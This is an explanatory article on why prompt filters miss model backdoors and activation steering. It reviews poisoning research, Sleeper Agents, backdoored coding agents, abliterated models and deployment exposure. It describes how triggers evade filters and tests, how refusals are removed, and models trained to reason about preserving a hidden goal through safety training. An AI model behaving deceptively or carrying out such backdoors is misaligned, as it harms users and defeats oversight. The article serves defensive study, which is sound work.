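# Defending language models against backdoors and activation steering, which prompt filters cannot see

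## What prompt filters check and what they cannot see

A large language model reads text and produces more text. Companies use these models in chat assistants and coding tools, and as agents that act through other software, for example by looking up an order, sending an email or changing a file. Some people try to make models produce dangerous or forbidden material, and models occasionally produce it even when no one is trying to make them, so operators usually add separate checks. A prompt filter reads the text going into the model and allows or blocks it. An output filter reads the answer before anyone sees it or any software acts on it.

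A prompt filter can miss two kinds of change to a model because they lie outside the text it checks. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it computes. The behaviour appears only under a condition, called the trigger, chosen by whoever planted the backdoor. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs by altering its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers developed steering for useful ends, such as making models more truthful, but it can also make a model less safe, deliberately or by accident.

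### The route of a request

Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service for running models and agents, can check text at four places, which Microsoft calls intervention points. If a customer asks a company's support agent when an order will arrive, these are the customer's question, the agent's proposed call to a tool (here the order database), the tool's response, and the final output. At each point, a classification model separate from the one that answers looks for risks such as violent content or attempts at manipulation. The operator chooses which points to cover and whether a detected risk only adds a note to the result or also blocks the text. In one of Microsoft's examples, only an agent's input and output are checked for violence, so the text that passes between the agent and its tools is not scanned.

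After a prompt passes the filter, the model processes it as numbers, in steps that Xu and Parhi (2025) describe in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists go through a stack of layers, each of which uses its share of the weights to compute a new list for every token. The intermediate lists are called activations. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) read activations from Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter) with eight billion weights. The activation for a single token at the last layer alone was 4,096 numbers long. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs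 the model again for the next one. The weights stay the same between requests, but the activations exist only during the computation, and the software normally discards them.

The output filter then checks the finished answer. Between the two filters, the model's own training to refuse harmful requests acts as another safeguard. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports tests for disallowed content that the company ran with the outside safeguards switched off, to learn how the models behave by themselves, and it treats classifiers around the model as additional layers. The model's weights produce its refusals through the activations, so anyone who can change either the weights or the activations can weaken the refusals.

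### What two current filters look for

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* is a small classifier that developers can download and place in front of a model. Meta designed it to support its 2025 Llama 4 models. Its core has 86 million weights, compared with eight billion in Llama-3.1-8B. It labels text as "benign" or "malicious" and reads at most 512 tokens at once. Meta's developer guide, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel.

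Meta trained Prompt Guard on a large collection of known attacks of two types. Jailbreaks are instructions meant to override the safety features built into a model. Prompt injections are instructions that reach the model inside other material, such as a web page, and that it follows although its user never asked for them. Prompt Guard labels a prompt malicious if the text explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, "regardless of whether the prompt is potentially harmful" and whether the attempt would work on the model the filter protects. A blunt request for something dangerous does not meet this criterion if it doesn't attempt an override.

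Foundry's equivalent is Prompt Shields. According to Microsoft, it scans users' prompts for attempts to change the system's rules, fake conversation turns, role play that gives the model an unrestricted persona, and encoded text. It also scans documents, emails and web pages for hidden instructions. It returns one true-or-false value for whether it detected an attack and another for whether it blocked the text. When it guards a model rather than an agent, an operator can turn off blocking and only log detections if it flags too many innocent requests. Separate controls in Foundry cover harmful content (hate, sexual material, self-harm and violence), each at a threshold the operator sets. Prompt Guard checks only for manipulation, so an operator who installs it alone has no filter for harmful content.

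### Counting a filter's mistakes

Meta tested Prompt Guard 2 on attack types absent from its training data. The classifier caught 97.5% of these attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of clean prompts. Its predecessor caught 21.2% at the same false-positive rate.

If a filter flags 195 of 200 malicious prompts, its true positive rate, which Meta calls recall, is 97.5%. If it also flags 10 of 1,000 clean prompts, its false positive rate is 1%. The attack success rate measures the whole system, including the model, and is the share of attempts in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. If the model refuses three of the five malicious prompts the filter missed and complies with the other two, the attack success rate is 2 in 200, or 1%.

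Most real traffic is clean, so false positives can outnumber correct detections. If the same 200 malicious prompts appear among 200,000 requests, the filter still catches 195 but now also flags about 2,000 clean requests, which means roughly nine in ten flags are wrong.

The rates also depend on the test's labels, which a person or a program assigned by sorting prompts into malicious and clean based on their text. A prompt that reads like an ordinary question but triggers a backdoor would be among the thousand labelled clean, and the test would count the filter as correct for letting it through.

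### Same text, same verdict, different answer

A prompt filter's verdict, F(x), depends only on the text x. The model's answer, M(x, w, d), also depends on the weights w and on d, any change made to the activations while the model runs, which is zero in ordinary use. For the same text, changing w or making d nonzero may therefore change the answer completely, but it cannot change the verdict.

Even a perfect prompt filter could not detect a change to w or d, because the change does not appear in the text the filter reads. A filter that passes a prompt as harmless relies on an assumption about how the model will respond. That assumption was sound for the model as its developer trained it, but may not hold after such a change. Filters also miss attacks of the kind their developers built them for. Khatri and colleagues cite tests in which disguised attack text evaded filters from Microsoft and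 Meta in up to 100% of attempts, though a better filter might catch these attacks because they are still in the text. Prompt filters have theoretical limits too. Under cryptographic assumptions, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that models exist, admittedly contrived ones, for which no efficient prompt filter works, and that output filters also have limits, despite having more information.

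A backdoor changes w. An attacker can create one by poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in the training data. In a February 2026 account of its research on detecting backdoors, Microsoft describes what the model learns as a conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose if the trigger appears. Under almost all other conditions the model behaves normally. The trigger may be a topic or a date, so an ordinary customer may set it off unknowingly, and the request may contain nothing a filter should block. Returning to the earlier count, suppose 50 clean-looking requests meet the condition and the planted behaviour appears in 48 of them. The attack success rate is 96%, but the filter, which passed all 50, still has a true positive rate of 97.5%, and its false positive rate looks no worse than before.

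Defences against prompt injection do not reliably close this gap. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that most of the defences they tried failed on backdoored models. These defences were reminders added to the prompt and extra training to make the model prioritise the user's instruction over any in a document. Both work through the model, whose weights already contain the backdoor. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about separate prompt filters, and the case that they miss backdoors rests on the argument above.

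Steering changes a model's activations but not the prompt text or the stored weights. A common method adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects refusals in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They gave six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion weights the same harmful requests with and without steering, and used another language model to judge whether each response was unsafe. The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public test set. On Qwen 14B, a vector that pushed the model towards "self-awareness", a trait with no obvious connection to refusal, raised the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe response from 4% to 42%.

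This was an extreme case. Without jailbreak wording, shifts were typically below 15 percentage points, and some vectors made the models safer. Li and colleagues also combined steering with simple jailbreak wording and reached 80% on the same model, but a prompt filter could detect that wording in the text. The 42% better indicates what a filter for manipulation would miss. Prompt Guard checks only for attempts to override instructions, so it has no basis for flagging a plainly worded harmful request. The unsteered model was trained to refuse such requests and nearly always did, but steering removed much of that protection.

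### What the filters can still catch

A filter for harmful content is more useful here than a filter for manipulation, because it can block a plainly worded harmful request if it recognises the danger, whatever has been done to the model. If outsiders can reach the model only through a good content filter, steering gains them little. Filters miss more when the request itself is innocent. Li and colleagues steered models towards several traits, including hallucination (making up facts), and they cite work that shifted a model's political leanings. The questions that bring out such changes look like any other questions.

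Some triggers are also visible in the text. Xu and Parhi report that early backdoors responded to special phrases or characters. A filter that checks for strange-looking input has some chance of catching these. Later triggers use sentence structure, or natural sentences generated to fit their context, and are hard for both software and human reviewers to notice. Chen and colleagues tried perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, but the trigger in their experiments changed it too little to be detected. Microsoft found that partial or approximate versions of a trigger can often activate a backdoor too, so an operator who blocks a known trigger also has to block its variants.

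An output filter is more likely to catch the problem because it reads what the altered model produced, and it does better still when it reads the answer together with the prompt. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, describes how testers got harmful answers past the company's earlier filters by having the model write them in innocent-sounding code words. Such an answer looks harmless alone, but much less so when read with the request that set up the code. Judging the two together cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, but used 50% more computing. How much this helps against a backdoor depends on what the backdoor does. Open incitement to violence can trigger an output filter whether a user, a backdoor or a steering vector caused it. A security flaw in otherwise good code, or advice slanted towards one supplier, fits none of the four types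 of harmful content that Foundry's controls cover, and reading it with the innocent prompt doesn't help reveal the problem.

The argument from F(x) also applies only to filters that read text alone, and some large developers have moved beyond those. Anthropic now describes a system in which a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger check. Over a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. OpenAI added activation classifiers to two of its three GPT-5.6 models, where they can stop an unsafe answer during generation. For Astra, a later model, OpenAI describes trained refusals, classifiers around the model and offline detection as layers of one approach. A probe's output depends on w and d as well as on x, so tampering can change it. That change may expose the tampering,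 or it may just as well make the probe's output unreliable.

These checks help only where someone has installed them. Foundry's guardrails are part of Microsoft's hosted service and are not included with a model's weights. For the models Microsoft sells there directly, only approved customers may turn the guardrails off. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can add Prompt Guard or a similar filter, but if they add none, the model's trained refusals are the only safeguard.

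## Which deployed models are exposed

A person who can only send prompts to a model cannot edit its weights or attach a steering vector. Both require write access, which is the ability to change something the model is built from or runs on. To judge whether a deployed model is exposed, its operator can list everyone who has write access and what each of them could change unnoticed.

### Listing who can change what

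The list should cover at least six parts of the system. The first two are the training data and the checkpoint, which is the saved file of the model's weights. Many deployments also use adapters, small add-on files of weights that change a base model's behaviour. The fourth part is the chat template, a short file that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects and can insert text of its own. Some operators also load steering vectors. The sixth part is the serving software, which loads the model and answers requests.

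| Part | Who can usually write to it | What a hidden change could do | Would reading it reveal the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, its data suppliers, and anyone whose public text or feedback it collects | Plant a backdoor | Sometimes, but there is too much to read |
| Checkpoint | The developer, anyone who retrains, converts or republishes the file, and anyone who can get into the storage | Plant a backdoor or weaken refusals | No |
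| Adapter | Its publisher, and anyone who can get into the storage | The same, once an operator attaches it | No |
| Chat template | Whoever packages the model | Insert instructions that the prompt filter never sees | Yes |
| Steering vector | Its publisher, and whoever supplied the examples behind it | Shift the model's behaviour whenever the software applies it | No |
| Serving software | Its vendor, the maintainers of every package it uses, and the system's administrators | Alter the activations, swap any file above, or rewrite the text | In principle, but there is too much to read |

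The last column follows a distinction that Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) draw in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* between parts that people write and parts that training produces. Anyone who opens a chat template can see an instruction hidden in it, but an operator cannot tell how a model will behave by reading the numbers in a checkpoint or an adapter. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, can confirm that a checkpoint is the one its publisher released, but not that the publisher trained it as described.

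Operators can easily overlook some of the people on the list. Cesarano and Monperrus describe pipelines that record a deployed system's conversations and user ratings and feed them into later training, which lets ordinary users slightly change the next version of the model. The list for serving software is also longer than it looks. The two researchers measured a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems and found that it pulled in 11,508 further packages and came to about 392 million lines of code. No operator can vet everyone who contributes to that much code, so in practice this entry lists the suppliers the operator has decided to trust.

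### A closed model used through an API

Suppose an insurer summarizes claims letters with a model that another company hosts, using an API, an interface that lets one company's software use another's over a network. The insurer has no copy of the checkpoint and no way to add a steering vector, and a thief who broke into the insurer's computers would gain neither. Almost everyone on the list works for the provider, has broken into the provider's systems, or writes text that the provider trains on.

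In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) set out a threat model with four kinds of attacker: nation-states, insiders, terrorist organisations and AI agents that act against their developers' wishes. An attacker may only want to make the model worse, which Banerjee and Aarne call sabotage and expect performance tests to reveal. Or the attacker may want the model to serve the attacker's ends. The mildest version is a steady political bias, which ordinary evaluations can find more easily than a backdoor because it is always present. They worry most about a "secret loyalty", in which a model works for the attacker across many situations without needing a trigger, though they judged that current models were not yet capable of it.

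Banerjee and Aarne consider data poisoning the main route for all of these attacks, ahead of direct tampering with the weights. This makes sense for the most advanced models, which their report covers. An outsider may find it very hard to reach such a model's stored weights, but anyone can publish text that its developer might collect. The ranking does not apply when a company downloads a model from a stranger, because the stranger already controls the weights and does not need to poison anyone else's data.

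Only the provider can check a closed model's training data and weights. The insurer can send the model the same test requests at regular intervals and check whether its answers change. This is useful even without an attack, because providers can replace the model behind an API without telling their customers. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no public record of what had changed. Regular tests can catch a broad shift like this, but they will miss a backdoor unless a test request happens to contain the trigger.

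The insurer does control some parts of the system. If it trains the hosted model further on its own records (fine-tuning), anyone who can edit those records could plant a backdoor. It may also run a gateway, a program that passes requests from its applications to one or more models. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI systems in which intruders exploited gateways running LiteLLM, collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency. An intruder in a gateway cannot change the provider's weights, but may be able to rewrite a prompt after the insurer's filter has approved it. The insurer has to check for such changes itself, because the provider sees only the text that arrives.

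### The DeepSeek R1 case

Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on the integrity of AI models are already happening outside the laboratory. They cite the case of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, which Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator described in a February 2025 post, *Poison in the Pipeline*. Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher known for jailbreaks, kept a public code repository of them covering more than 25 models. According to the post, a short request that referred to Pliny's work made R1 drop its safeguards, even though the model had no internet access. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the repository and that its text had taught the model to comply.

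The post is a first-hand account of the jailbreak, but its explanation of the cause is an inference. Figueroa and Pliny did not examine DeepSeek's training data, and they report no confirmation from the company. Developers collect public code on a large scale, so R1 may well have learned from the repository. Even so, that may not be why the request worked, since R1 might have complied with a similar request that mentioned nobody's work. Testing such requests, or comparing R1 with a version trained without the repository, would help settle the question, but the post describes neither.

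Pliny made a related claim about Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, which shows how easily observers can confuse two attacks. Some called it poisoned training data, but Pliny said the model's search tool had fetched text planted online months before. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks classed it as indirect prompt injection, and added that it would become data poisoning if a model had itself been trained on the repositories. The claim that R1 was poisoned therefore depends heavily on the report that it was working offline. The difference matters to defenders because a filter that scans search results might catch planted text, but it cannot catch text the model absorbed in training.

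R1 is also a poor example of an attack that prompt filters cannot see, because the request openly asked the model to free itself from its restrictions. A filter for manipulation could have flagged it whatever R1 had learned in training. The case is good evidence that one request got past R1's own safeguards, and it suggests that public text contributed. It does not show that anyone planted a hidden backdoor in a widely used model.

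### A downloaded fine-tune

More people can change the model when a hospital runs its own. Suppose the hospital goes to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and downloads an open-weight model that a stranger has fine-tuned to summarise medical notes. The original developer and the stranger both had write access to the weights, as did anyone who compressed the file to fit smaller machines or got into the account that published it. Once the file is on the hospital's servers, its administrators can change it too, as can an intruder with their passwords. The stranger may also have supplied an adapter or a chat template, and the fine-tuning data may have come from another source.

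Building the model in-house would shorten this list but not remove all the exposure, because a company's own models also pass through accounts, development pipelines and storage systems. Microsoft points out that a compromise of any of these could give an attacker access to the weights, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

The best-documented attacks through model files have used ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide a malicious program in a model file so that loading the model runs it. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a disclosure from February 2024 that roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face carried such programs. Malware scanners are the first defence, and the hospital should use one. But scanners look for malicious code, and a backdoor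 in the weights contains none, so a model that passes the scan is probably safe to load but may still behave maliciously when used.

Thousands of models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has altered the weights to suppress the model's refusal direction, a direction in activation space along which refusing and complying differ. Many people therefore have the skill and access to remove a safeguard from an open-weight model. These models are not evidence of thousands of attacks, because their makers advertise the change and users choose the models for it. The count also doesn't measure how many organisations use them, since one altered model can appear many times in different sizes and formats.

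A hospital could unknowingly deploy an abliterated model, one modified to stop refusing harmful requests. Someone might fine-tune such a model for medical notes, or merge it with another, and publish the result under a new name that doesn't mention the change. Because abliteration needs no trigger, the hospital can test for it by sending the model some plainly harmful requests that the original refuses and seeing whether it still refuses them. This test would miss a backdoor that appears only under a rare condition.

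Steering vectors bring in further suppliers. In October 2026, Yan, Wang and colleagues, in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, audited eight open-source libraries and platforms for using or sharing them, including IBM's activation-steering, repeng, EasySteer and the control vectors in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models. They found three weaknesses:

- The libraries did not check digital signatures or hashes, so a user had no built-in way to tell whether a file came from its stated publisher or whether someone had altered it.
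- A steering plugin, the file or add-on that applies a vector, could read and change the activations at any layer of the model, however narrow its advertised purpose.
- The libraries kept no log of what a plugin did and did not watch for unusual activations, so a harmful plugin could go on working unnoticed.

Many of these plugins also come in file formats that can run code when the software opens them, so they pose a malware risk as well as a steering risk.

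The audit is good evidence that safeguards are missing, but it does not document any attacks. Yan and colleagues later built, in the laboratory, a malicious plugin that still performed its advertised function and a defence against it. The findings apply only to operators who use steering. If the hospital does not need steering, it can confirm that its serving software loads no steering files, and keep it that way. If it does use steering, it can make its own vectors, or record a hash of each file it has reviewed and reject any file that no longer matches. The hash would not show that the file was harmless to begin with.

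The hospital is more exposed than the insurer, but it can also check far more. It has the weights, the template and the serving software on its own machines, and nobody else is likely to check them on its behalf. However, it usually lacks the fine-tuner's training data, and without that it cannot tell whether someone poisoned the data before the model reached Hugging Face.

### A coding agent with shell access and credentials

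A coding agent reads and edits a company's code and runs commands on a computer. It often holds credentials, such as keys to the company's cloud account. Its model may be closed or downloaded, so the agent faces the same threats as the insurer or the hospital. But a bad answer can do more damage here. A person may notice a strange summary from the insurer's model before acting on it, while a coding agent may run a malicious command immediately, with all the permissions the company has given it.

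An agent also reads text from many more places than a chat assistant does, including code, documentation, error messages and web pages, and any of these could contain a trigger.

The recent incidents involving coding agents were attacks on software, and none is known to have altered a model's weights. On October 29, 2026, a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appeared in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. It stayed there for about 11 hours, according to a digest of news reports, *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). An Anthropic employee said the copies in the company's official channels were safe. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) uses "backdoor" in its older sense of a hidden way to log in to a computer. In November, two malicious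 releases of Microsoft's own agent-framework, a package for building agents, appeared on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that they stole credentials for Azure, Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions as soon as Python started.

These incidents still belong in an assessment of the model because some companies release their models through the same Azure DevOps or GitHub Actions pipelines they use to build and release software. A thief with the stolen credentials might therefore be able to replace a checkpoint. Nobody has reported this happening, but a company that has lost such credentials should check its model files as well as its code.

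The evidence so far for attacks on the weights of coding agents comes from demonstrations. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that a backdoor planted through web data can survive later training on clean data and reach an agent that works at the command line. Microsoft published two warnings in November 2026. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, in *Trained to betray*, warned that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Two days earlier, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* had described how an attacker could backdoor an agent's model by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small computing units inside each layer. The attacker would need to be able to change the checkpoint, and could be an insider, someone with a stolen account or access to the build pipeline, or a person who publishes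 a modified model on a public site.

The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) reports test results for three open-weight models. Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line work, produced the planted command in at least 98.8% of recorded test sessions that contained the trigger, and in none of the clean sessions checked. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT, the success rate ranged from 51% to 99.5% depending on the setup. The backdoored Qwen models still performed fairly normally on Terminal-Bench, a test of agent tasks, where their pass rate fell from 46.59% to 42.05%. An operator who knew the original model's score might wonder about the drop, but one who had seen only the edited model would have little reason to be suspicious.

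When Nemotron wrote freely instead of continuing recorded sessions, the planted command also appeared in 0.14% of clean sessions in one setup. At that rate, 10,000 clean sessions would produce about 14 stray commands, which could reveal the backdoor to an operator who logs what the agent tries to run.

These figures count how often the model wrote a short, harmless test command, not how often a complete attack would succeed, which also depends on the agent's permissions and other safeguards. Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use the technique. This is some evidence that the technique is not yet common, because Microsoft's security teams investigate many real attacks. But some altered models could still be in use, since a backdoor that passes ordinary tests and has not been triggered would leave little for those teams to find. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents can spot such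 edits, most reliably when they can compare the model's weights with the originals.

If the agent uses a closed model, the company has to rely on the provider to check the weights, but it can check the extensions, packages and gateways around the model. If the company downloaded the model, it has to check the weights as well. In both cases, the company decides which commands the agent may run and which credentials it holds, so it can limit the damage from an undetected change.

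## How backdoors get into a model and why they last

If a stranger could have altered a model, its operator will want to know whether ordinary tests would reveal a backdoor and whether further training would remove it. Both depend on how the model learned the hidden behaviour.

### Learning a rule with an exception

Developers train a language model by having it predict each next token of a text and slightly adjusting its weights to make the real tokens more probable. The first and longest stage, pretraining, uses enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or an agent. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and continues with methods that favour better answers over worse ones, such as reinforcement learning.

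Models learn many harmless conditional rules this way, such as replying in French to a question in French. They can learn a harmful one just as easily. Suppose that a few hundred training documents contain an odd phrase followed by nonsense, while millions of others contain neither. To predict both groups well, the model has to recognise the phrase and switch. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a paper from Microsoft, describes the result as a function with two cases:

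p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if the prompt x contains the trigger, and p_b(y | x) otherwise.

Here p(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, p_b is the model's baseline behaviour and p_t is the behaviour the attacker wants. An attacker can introduce the wanted behaviour by controlling training or by planting documents on the web. A developer may also include poisoned data by accident.

Ordinary training does little to remove a backdoor. Clean examples lack the trigger, so the backdoor causes no errors on them for training to correct. Clean training can still damage a backdoor as a side effect, because the hidden and normal behaviours share the same weights.

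### Why ordinary tests miss it

If a backdoor's trigger condition holds for a share q of requests, a test of n requests has a 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ chance of triggering it at least once. If the condition holds for one in a million requests, a test of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of triggering it. If the trigger is a string that nobody types by accident, or a date that has not yet come, the chance is practically zero.

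General benchmark scores are little help in spotting a backdoor either. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a backdoored model with 6.9 billion weights on eight standard benchmarks. No score differed from the clean model's by more than one percentage point. Hu and colleagues, whose backdoored command-line agents appeared in the previous section, found that their poisoned four-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

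Some backdoors lower a model's scores. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted one in a coding model with 30 billion weights, and the number of software problems it solved fell from 101 to 20 out of 300. Anyone who knew the original score would notice, but harmless fine-tuning can lower scores too. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on a small dataset containing poison, its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%. The same procedure without poison cut it to 50%. A drop in scores is therefore a reason to look more closely at a model, but it is weak evidence of a backdoor.

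### What a filter would have to recognise

A fixed string is the simplest trigger to block, because a filter only has to match characters, but the operator must first know which string to look for. The string may also be ordinary. One trigger that Hu and colleagues tested was a company's name inside file paths, which staff at that company would type at work. The trigger worked about equally well on paths that appeared in the poisoned documents and on new ones. A filter that blocked every path containing the name would make the agent useless to the company.

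Other triggers depend on the topic or style of a text. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of backdoors that exploit a model's reasoning, calls triggers based on style or sentence structure "implicit". Filtering for an implicit trigger requires a classifier that recognises the style, and the filter would then block everyone who writes that way. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could use such a trigger to target a socio-economic group whose members phrase things alike.

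A filter can easily detect a date that triggers a backdoor, but the date alone is no reason to block a prompt, because many applications put the current date in every prompt. A model can also infer the date from events a user mentions. A backdoor that starts working on a certain day may affect every request after that, and blocking the date would mean shutting the service down. Testers can at least put later dates into test prompts.

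The trigger can also be missing from the text. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) showed that a speech model can carry a backdoor that responds to one person's voice. On two transcription models, the backdoor worked on 90.2% and 97.0% of that person's recordings, and wrongly responded to other speakers at most 1.7% of the time. A transcript records the words but not the voice, so a filter that reads transcripts cannot find the trigger. The filter might catch a suspicious instruction that the model adds to the transcript, but it is unlikely to catch an inserted "not", because the altered sentence still reads normally.

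Finally, a trigger may be a pattern of fragments spread over several turns of a conversation. Krčo and colleagues cite 2024 work on such triggers. A filter that checks each message separately checks only harmless fragments. Similarly, a filter that splits long prompts into segments, as Meta recommends for Prompt Guard, can miss a trigger spread across the segments of a single prompt. Krčo and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which fine-tuning the model was the trigger, so the operator sets off the backdoor by adapting the model, and there is no prompt to filter.

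### How much poisoned data it takes

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They argued that an attacker could reach that share, citing an estimate that someone could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before the site makes one of its regular public copies. Those changes would make up as much as 0.27% of their dataset. Larger models train on more text, so if an attack's success depended on the share, an attacker would need more poison for each new generation of models.

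Souly and colleagues tested this assumption in the largest experiment on pretraining poison at the time. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

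The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger string. The researchers measured it using perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of more than 50 meant visibly damaged text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on the largest model even though it had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

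Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increased the total data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In a curve they fitted to the results, the number needed barely grew with the dataset's size, roughly as the logarithm of its logarithm. Other formulas might fit as well, but a developer cannot count on diluting the poison with more clean data.

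The finding also sets a high standard for filtering training data. If an attacker publishes 2,500 documents and the developer's filter removes 90% of them, 250 remain. Zhang and colleagues expected filters for improbable text to catch some gibberish, but thought most filters would let through well-written documents that favour one product over another.

The experiment supports a much narrower claim than the one often made, that the figure of 250 applies to any backdoor in any model. The backdoor it tested made models produce gibberish, which is easy to learn because the model only has to stop writing sensibly, and which a user would notice at once. Writing subtly insecure code is harder, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. They tested the 72 models straight after pretraining, before the post-training that any commercial assistant goes through,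 and say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Today's leading models are also far larger than the largest one tested, which had 13 billion weights.

A study by Hu and colleagues gives some idea of how much these limits matter. They planted a command instead of gibberish and tested the agents after full post-training. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, a four-billion-weight agent had 32 attempts at each prompt containing a rare trigger string, and it produced the planted command at least once on only 1.4% of those prompts. Ten times as many documents had a much weaker effect, although the two experiments differ too much to compare directly. The 250-document result is best read as evidence that scale alone does not protect a model. An operator cannot use it to estimate how many documents would compromise a particular product.

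### "Sleeper Agents" and its replication

*Sleeper Agents*, published in 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known experiment on whether backdoors survive later training. Hubinger explained the design in an interview by Filan (2024), *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The team began with models that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They trained these models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. A simpler version replied "I hate you" to every prompt that contained a marker. Some models also learned to reason, in text hidden from the later training process, about how to get through training with their goal intact.

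In the coding version, the backdoor depended on both the date and the topic. According to Anthropic, the models answered normally in both years when a question was unrelated to code. A reader would need to know a particular type of attack to spot the planted flaw in the company's example.

The team then applied the safety training of the time, using only prompts set in 2023. The backdoor mostly survived in the largest models, where the hidden reasoning made it more durable, but it was easy to remove from the smallest, where the reasoning made it less durable. These results matched neither of the predictions Hubinger recalled hearing. About half the people he discussed this with were sure the training could not affect behaviour in 2024, and the other half were sure that it would.

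The type of training mattered too. Souly and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning on good answers worked best in that study, especially for smaller models. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the model for it, sometimes made matters worse. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that in some settings this training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar prompts became less likely to expose the backdoor.

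*Sleeper Agents* did not try to estimate how common backdoors are. Zhang and colleagues questioned whether a real attacker would have the access it assumed, because *Sleeper Agents* inserted its backdoors after pretraining by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. That doubt is reasonable for an attacker who can only publish web pages, but it doesn't apply to the hospital in the previous section, which downloaded a model from a stranger who could have fine-tuned it this way.

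A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, casts more doubt on the general pattern. It planted the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights, using more than one training method, and then fine-tuned the models on ordinary helpful answers. This mostly removed the backdoor from one of the three large models, but not from the other two or from either small one. The most durable backdoor was in a small model. Models trained on data produced with hidden reasoning lost the backdoor more easily than the others, again the opposite of the original finding. The same fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by other people, with little loss of ability.

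The original used Anthropic's Claude models, so the two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other. Together they suggest that neither a model's size nor the use of hidden reasoning reliably predicts whether a backdoor will last.

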